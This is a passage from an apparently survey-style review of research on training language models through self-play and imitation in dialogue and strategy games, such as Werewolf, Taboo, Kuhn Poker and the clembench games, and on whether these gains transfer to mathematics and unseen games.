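He and colleagues conclude that the result of the game is a sufficient signal for training social play, while Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is not a reliable one. But He and colleagues gave their model much more help. It had already imitated winning players, its teammates had received the same training, and it trained on three games at once. Zhang and colleagues describe no such preparation for the runs in which they used winning or losing as the reward. If a model rarely makes a sensible accusation, reinforcement learning has few good examples to reward, just as Hua and colleagues' buyer could not learn to open with a low offer when it almost never tried.

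The two studies also measured success differently. Zhang et al. tracked one player's reward during training, and that reward depends heavily on how untrained teammates vote. He et al. used the model for every player on a team and replayed the same set of games before and after training.

*One Model, All Roles* (February 2026) supports this reading. It trained Qwen3-4B by self-play in Werewolf with a reward based only on who won, and the werewolves' share of wins rose from about 55% to 72%. Training failed without additional measures, so the researchers first trained the model to imitate expert human games, used GPT-5 to cancel the credit for badly formed or repetitive turns, and stopped training when the language began to degrade.

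The two studies are therefore compatible on whether a win-or-lose reward works. It can improve a model that already plays passably and has something to keep its language stable, but it is unreliable otherwise.

They differ more on what the model learns. Zhang et al. measured deduction directly, by asking players whom they suspected. He et al. counted votes, and a villager who repeats the Seer's speech will vote correctly without having deduced anything. Their results are strong evidence that a team can learn to coordinate from winning and losing, but weaker evidence that a player can learn to work out who is lying in the same way.

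The effect of Zhang and colleagues' remedy is also hard to attribute to any one cause, because the remedy both changed the reward and trained a whole side. They report that rewarding only wins was unstable in preliminary runs of the full games, but give no figures. Isolating the reward's effect would still require starting from a model that has imitated good play, training one copy with each reward on the same games, and comparing how well the two copies identify their opponents.

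## From games to other tasks: SPIRAL, Playpen and tests outside the training games

Hua and colleagues tested their negotiation models on other negotiations, and He and colleagues tested their hidden-role models on other hidden-role games. A stronger claim is that training on games also makes a model better at problems with no other player, such as school mathematics.

Cheng and colleagues made this claim for their method, SPAG, in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024). In their game, Adversarial Taboo, an attacker who knows a target word talks with a defender who doesn't. The attacker tries to get the defender to say the word by accident, while the defender tries to work out the word and announce it first. If the word is "river", the attacker might ask where the defender likes to fish. The winner gets 1 point and the loser −1, and the training program gives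 earlier turns a smaller share of this result. The model first imitated games played by GPT-4, then learned from games against itself, and its scores on several reasoning tests rose.

The training method may not be especially strong. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) applied it to six board, card and dice games. The model's average win rate against four opponents rose from 32% to 42%, but a model trained only to imitate moves from won games reached 44%.

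### Three small games, only one with talk

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, made the best-known case for transfer to mathematics. They trained models by self-play on three games at once:

| Game | What a player does | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Marks a square on a 3×3 grid | None |
| Kuhn Poker | Holds one of three cards and checks, bets, calls or folds | None |
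| Simple Negotiation | Trades wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, which each player values differently | Offers, counter-offers and any arguments for them |

In each game, a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. This turns the trading game into a contest. In an ordinary negotiation, two players who both gain from a trade would each score well, but here the best result they can share is a draw.

One model plays both seats, and before each move it writes out its reasoning. The two seats are not equally good. By the end of training, whoever moved first was winning 62% of self-play games. Like Lewis and colleagues in 2017, Liu and colleagues credit the model's words with the result, *R*, minus a running average of past results, but they keep a separate average, *b*, for each seat in each game:

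A = R − b, where b ← 0.95 · b + 0.05 · R after each game.

If a game had those odds and no draws, the average would be 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 for the first player and −0.24 for the second. A win would then earn a credit of 0.76 for the first player and 1.24 for the second, for whom winning is harder.

A single average for both seats would not help, because the two results in a zero-sum game always average to zero. When Liu and colleagues trained without the separate averages, the model gradually stopped reasoning and wrote only its move, such as "bet". Its average score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%.

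### Scores on mathematics and science

Liu and colleagues tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and an exam covering many subjects (MMLU-Pro). None of these appeared in training. For comparison, they trained other copies of each model to imitate 25,000 winning games by the larger Qwen3-32B. The table gives averages over the eight tests. "Base" models have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

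| Starting model | Before | Imitation of games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 74.3 | 71.9 | 75.3 |

The averages in the last row come from the eight individual scores and differ from those Liu and colleagues print for that model, 74.1 before self-play and 75.9 after.

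The result for the smallest base model held across three random seeds, with self-play averaging 44.5 and imitation 39.6, each within about half a point.

SPIRAL is evidence about games in general more than about dialogue games, because most of the gain is possible without conversation. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.4 when trained on Kuhn Poker alone and 41.3 when trained on noughts and crosses alone. Simple Negotiation, the only one of the three games in which players talk, helped least, at 40.0.

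### Self-play compared with a fixed opponent

Liu and colleagues also trained the 4B model on Kuhn Poker against fixed opponents. It averaged 33.4 on the eight tests after training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 29.6 after training against Mistral-Small-3, compared with 34.0 before any training and 43.4 after self-play. They conclude that the model learns to exploit a fixed opponent's habits but has to develop real reasoning when its opponent improves along with it.

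The learner did come to exploit Gemini, as its win rate against that model rose from 0% to 62.5%. But learning to exploit one poker player should not make a model worse at mathematics, and the score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 73.4 to 69.2 with Gemini and to 64.0 with Mistral. These runs seem to have damaged skills the model already had. One possible reason is that the learner lost nearly every game at first, so training mostly taught it which outputs to avoid.

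Zhang and colleagues also found that self-play worked best. They compared it with training against a random player and against search programs of six strengths, and the model trained by self-play won most often against new opponents. A much weaker or stronger opponent made the results predictable, which left fewer distinct moves to learn from. But self-play did worst in He and colleagues' hidden-role games, so its advantage may not extend beyond two-player contests.

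### Learning to answer in the right form

A base model can be able to solve a problem and still score zero because the scoring program can't find its answer. Game training could raise the score by making answers easier for the program to find, without improving the model's reasoning.

There are strong signs that the untrained model had this trouble. Its self-play games lasted 1.7 moves on average, although a win at noughts and crosses takes at least five. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash it won 17.5% of its noughts and crosses games, while a player choosing random squares won 24.5%. It must often have lost by making an illegal or unreadable move. Octothinker scored 22.1% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among the four options would give 25%.

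Training on games also teaches the model a habit that helps it on the tests. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) builds on SPIRAL's code, and its prompts for both games and mathematics ask the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. A model that learns to box its moves in poker will therefore probably box its answers in algebra too.

Imitation partly controls for this explanation because the imitated games use the same format, but the model also copies the reasoning of a much larger model. The gain from imitation was 54% as large as the gain from self-play for Qwen3-4B-Base and 65% as large for Qwen3-8B-Base. Doubling the number of imitated games added almost nothing, so self-play seems to contribute something that more examples do not. For Octothinker, the gain from imitation was only 15% as large, which is evidence against the format explanation unless imitation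 failed to teach that model the format outside the games. A better control would reward a model only for giving a readable answer, but Liu and colleagues report no such run.

### Longer reasoning and the choice of Qwen

During SPIRAL's training, the model's reasoning in the games shortened from about 4,060 tokens (words or word-pieces) per move to 1,610 after 128 steps, then lengthened to 2,030 after 400. Training on hard problems often lengthens models' reasoning overall, which can raise scores by itself. The early reasoning was probably long because the model rambled. Learning to finish its reasoning may have helped in mathematics as well, but this is a guess, because Liu and colleagues do not give the length of its mathematical solutions.

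The gains from self-play are also not peculiar to the Qwen models, since Octothinker, which belongs to the Llama family, gained 8 points. This was in doubt because *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) had shown that even random rewards can raise the mathematics scores of some Qwen models, apparently by bringing out habits they already have, while doing little for other families. As a further check, Liu and colleagues trained against an opponent that moved at random, and performance collapsed.

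The amount of training a model has already had seems to matter more than its family. The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the three with assistant or reasoning training gained 1 to 2. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Self-play raised their assistant model's win rate in the six games from 32% to 50%, but its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, rose only from 70.54% to 70.65%.

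Liu and colleagues also compared games with ordinary training on 12,000 mathematics problems, again starting from Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Training | Average over the eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Games | 44.5 |
| Mathematics | 46.0 |
| Games, then mathematics | 46.5 |
| Mathematics, then games | 48.1 |

Training on three small games produced a gain of 10.5 points, almost as much as the 12 points from training on real mathematics problems. If the two kinds of training taught separate skills, their gains should roughly add up, but together they produced at most 14.1 points. This overlap suggests that both mainly teach the model to use abilities it acquired earlier. The 2.1 points that games add after mathematics are better evidence of something new, although they appear to come from a single run.

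The same is true of skill at the games themselves. After self-play on all three training games, the model won 59.5% of its matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash across six games, three of them unseen. The ordinary assistant version of the model, which had no game training, won 57.6%. The assistant was clearly better in Simple Negotiation (46.2% versus 33.2%). The trained model did better in Truth and Deception, an unseen game in which one player tries to mislead another in conversation (84.0% versus 75.5%).

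### Whether poker reasoning turns up in algebra

Liu and colleagues argue that the model carries particular ways of reasoning from games to mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 look for recurring patterns in 290 games of Kuhn Poker and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, it found the following:

| Pattern | Share of games | Share of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Going through cases one by one | 72% | 71% |
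| Calculating expected values | 78% | 28% |
| Spotting regularities | 35% | 45% |

A poker player with the lowest card might compare folding, which loses one chip, with calling, which is certain to lose two. Someone solving an equation might similarly try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Both work through cases, but the model's earlier training data will have included many solutions of this kind. The two percentages for each pattern measure only how common it is in each setting. To show that the model learned this from the games, Liu and colleagues would need to compare its solutions with those of a model that improved as much through other training.

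### A weaker rerun, and a reward for abstract reasoning

Feng and colleagues reran SPIRAL on Qwen3-4B-Base before testing their own method. The average over the same eight tests rose from 33.1 to 37.5, a gain of 4.4 points, compared with 10.5 in the original run. About half of the smaller gain came from one test, Minerva Math, and the AMC-23 score fell. Their run used roughly 30 GPU-hours and the original about 200, so the smaller gain doesn't mean the replication failed, but it does show that the size of the gain depends heavily on the training run.

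Their own method, Stratagem, tries to reward the kind of reasoning that should transfer. GPT-4 reads a sample of the games and gives each one two scores, and the games it doesn't read get the average scores of their batch. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is. "Compare the expected value of each option" scores high, while "a King usually wins" scores low. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts during the game. The new credit is

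A · φ + 0.2 · ψ,

where A is SPIRAL's credit for the result.

After a win worth 0.8, the reward is the full 0.8 for abstract reasoning and zero for purely game-specific reasoning, apart from the small ψ term. After a loss worth −1.2, the full penalty applies to abstract reasoning and none of it to game-specific reasoning. The formula therefore favours abstraction only after a win, and it relies on ψ to soften the penalty after a loss.

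Stratagem averaged 43.3 on the eight tests, 5.8 points more than the rerun of SPIRAL and about the same as SPIRAL's original result. Feng and colleagues stress that it doubled the score on the 2024 AIME from 10% to 20%, which means it solved three more of the 30 problems. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, Stratagem scored 77.9% and SPIRAL 77.4%, both about 10 points above the untrained model.

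In *MARSHAL*, Yuan et al. gave each turn its own credit, normalised the credits separately for each role, and added cooperative games to the competitive ones. They started from a Qwen3 model already trained as an assistant. Their average gain of 3.5% in teams of models is again modest for a model of that kind.

### Training that anticipates the other side's learning

Ordinary training improves a model's play against its counterpart as it is now. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that also accounts for how the counterpart will change in response.

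The tone game shows what this does. Let p be the probability that a player is firm and q the probability that the counterpart is. From the payoffs, the player expects

2 + p − q − 2pq,

and the counterpart expects 2 + q − p − 2pq. At the mixed equilibrium, both p and q are 1/2. A small increase in p then makes no difference to the player's payoff, so ordinary training leaves p alone. But if p rises above 1/2, the counterpart earns more by being firm less often, and its own training will lower q. Each small fall in q is worth twice as much to the player. Training with foresight therefore pushes the player to be firmer, because firmness teaches the counterpart to yield. If both sides train this way, both become firmer and more of their negotiations fail.

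Wang and colleagues avoided this conflict by training on one purely competitive game, SPAG's Taboo, and one purely cooperative game. In the cooperative game, a speaker names one feature per turn and a listener works out which object the speaker means. Both score more for finishing quickly. In one example, the speaker says "circle" and three circles fit. A careful listener rules out the rough one, because a speaker who meant it would have said "rough".

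They tested the models on seven standard situations from game theory, such as auctions and dividing up money, which did not appear in training:

| | Untrained | Imitation | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 51.5 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.7 | 61.0 | 62.1 | 64.3 |

Foresight adds 2 to 3 points over ordinary reinforcement learning, and imitation accounts for at least half of the total gain. The untrained averages in the table are calculated from the seven individual scores. Wang and colleagues instead print an average of 51.5 for untrained Qwen3-14B, which would double its apparent improvement. These tests are still games, so they show transfer to new games but provide no evidence about mathematics.

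### Playpen: cooperative games and three ways to learn

Cooperative word games require much more conversation than poker. *Playpen* builds on clembench, a collection of such games that researchers had used only to test models. In its version of Taboo, unlike SPAG's, the players are partners. One describes a word without using certain related words, and the other guesses it.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on seven games, including Taboo, three variants of the word puzzle Wordle, and a game in which one player describes a grid of characters for the other to draw. They held out the remaining games, including a text adventure and Codenames, where a one-word clue must point to several words. A model's score is the percentage of games it completes within the rules multiplied by the average quality of its play in those games.

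Playpen compared imitation of successful games, DPO and GRPO. DPO used pairs of whole conversations or single turns, with one from a successful game and the other from an unsuccessful game. For GRPO, the model played each game eight times and learned from its own scores.

| Training | Trained games, new instances | Unseen games | General questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 41.9 | 76.9 |
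| Imitation | 40.1 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 67.3 |
| Imitation, then DPO on whole conversations | 32.3 | 19.5 | 26.6 | 68.4 |
| Imitation, then DPO on single turns | 33.3 | 21.0 | 29.0 | 70.8 |
| GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 | 76.7 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 24.3 | 31.8 | 42.8 | 75.8 |

Imitation doubled the score on the trained games, but it slightly lowered the score on unseen games and made the model much worse at general question answering. GRPO improved the trained games much less, but it raised the score on unseen games by 9.3 points, with almost no loss elsewhere.

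On unseen games, GRPO raised the share of games completed from 55% to 67% and the quality of play from 45 to 50. The higher completion rate accounted for about two thirds of the overall gain. Much of what transferred was therefore the ability to follow an unfamiliar game's rules for a whole conversation, which is useful but different from choosing better clues.

GRPO also left scores on general questions unchanged, whereas SPIRAL produced large gains. The starting model may explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could already answer test questions and gained only 2 points from SPIRAL's games too.

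The damage from imitation also depends on the model. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, imitation raised the score on unseen games from 47.4 to 54.4 but still cut the score on general questions from 60.6 to 44.9. The researchers lacked the resources to train this model with GRPO, so they could not check whether GRPO's advantage persists at that size.

### A small model in the LM Playschool Challenge

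In 2026, the LM Playschool Challenge invited teams to train open models on these games without harming their other abilities. The organisers kept two test sets hidden, one with new instances of known games and one with unseen families of games.

In *Acquire, Repair, Preserve*, Li (2026) entered a model with only 2 billion parameters. The model first learned to imitate 9,522 examples from successful games. It then took part in most games properly but still made basic mistakes in Wordle. For example, it might guess "crane" again after being told that "crane" was wrong.

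Li then repaired these mistakes with DPO on single turns. A program took a position from a successful game and paired the good guess with a faulty one, such as a repeated word or one of the wrong length. Because both guesses followed the same conversation, training focused on the few words that mattered. When Li paired whole conversations instead, the model began adding chatty introductions that broke the rules, and it scored 12 in development tests, compared with 44 after imitation alone.

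The last step limited side effects by keeping only 85% of the change that training had made to each of the model's weights. The results of the official evaluation were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Known games, hidden instances | 13.4 | 41.2 |
| Unseen families of games | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| Standard tests | 44.2 | 44.1 |

The total score on standard tests did not change, but some individual scores changed a lot. The score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks rose from exactly zero to 30, probably because the scoring program could not read the untrained model's answers. The score for following instructions fell from 69 to 52.

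On the unseen families, the model completed slightly fewer games than before, and 82.5% of the improvement came from three new variants of Wordle. The repair therefore helped with games very similar to the one it targeted, but with little else. Oddly, the model still scored between 3 and 10 on hidden instances of the Wordle games it had trained on.

Even this small gain was unusual among the eleven entries. The table groups them by the size of their starting model and gives each one's change relative to the untrained model.

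| Starting model | Entries | Change on known games | Untrained score on unseen families | Change on unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 4 | +27.8 to +37.3 | 3.7 | +4.2 to +11.9 |
| 4B | 3 | −2.1 to +3.7 | 18.0 | −7.8 to −1.4 |
| 9B | 3 | −1.5 to +18.1 | 24.9 | −9.7 to −1.5 |
| 27B | 1 | −8.0 | 43.5 | −13.5 |

Every entry that started from a larger model got worse at unseen games. Size may not be the only reason, because the teams used different methods and all three 4B entries came from one team. But the 2B models had the most to gain from learning to take part in the games. The best of them scored 15.6, still below the untrained 4B model.

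### A map of transfer between games

If developers knew which games help with which others, they could choose what to train on. Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) tried to map these effects for clembench in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*. They split nine games by role, because giving clues in Taboo is a different task from guessing, and kept the 15 roles with enough data. For each role, they trained a specialist model to imitate 585 successful conversations, then tested every specialist on all 15 roles.

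A role's own specialist sometimes scored lower than a specialist trained for a different role. In GuessWhat, one player finds a hidden word by asking yes-or-no questions. The specialist trained to ask these questions did worse than the untrained model, while the specialist trained to draw a grid from a partner's instructions got the highest score, 0.47. At guessing words in Codenames, the specialist trained for that role scored 0.22, while the one trained to answer "yes" or "no" in GuessWhat scored 0.50.

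Training on games about grids and rooms transferred best, including to purely verbal games. Transfer was often one-way. The specialist in the text adventure did at least as well as the untrained model in eight other roles, but none of the other 14 specialists matched the untrained model in the adventure. One reason may be that an adventure requires tracking rooms and objects over many turns, which models rarely learn from word games. Hua and colleagues found similar asymmetries among negotiation tasks.

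Momentè and colleagues also looked for a way to avoid testing every pair. They subtracted the untrained model's weights from each specialist's and compared the resulting lists of weight changes. Specialists for the same game or role had similar lists, but this similarity hardly predicted which specialist would help in which game.

The individual numbers in the map are rough because each test used only 20 game instances. If a model wins a quarter of its games, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. Choosing the best of 14 other specialists also favours whichever was luckiest. The broad pattern across many pairs is more reliable than a single striking pair, such as drawing grids and asking questions.

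The map also covers only specialists trained by imitation. In Playpen, imitation lowered the 8B model's score on unseen games while GRPO raised it, so a map of specialists trained by reinforcement learning could look quite different.
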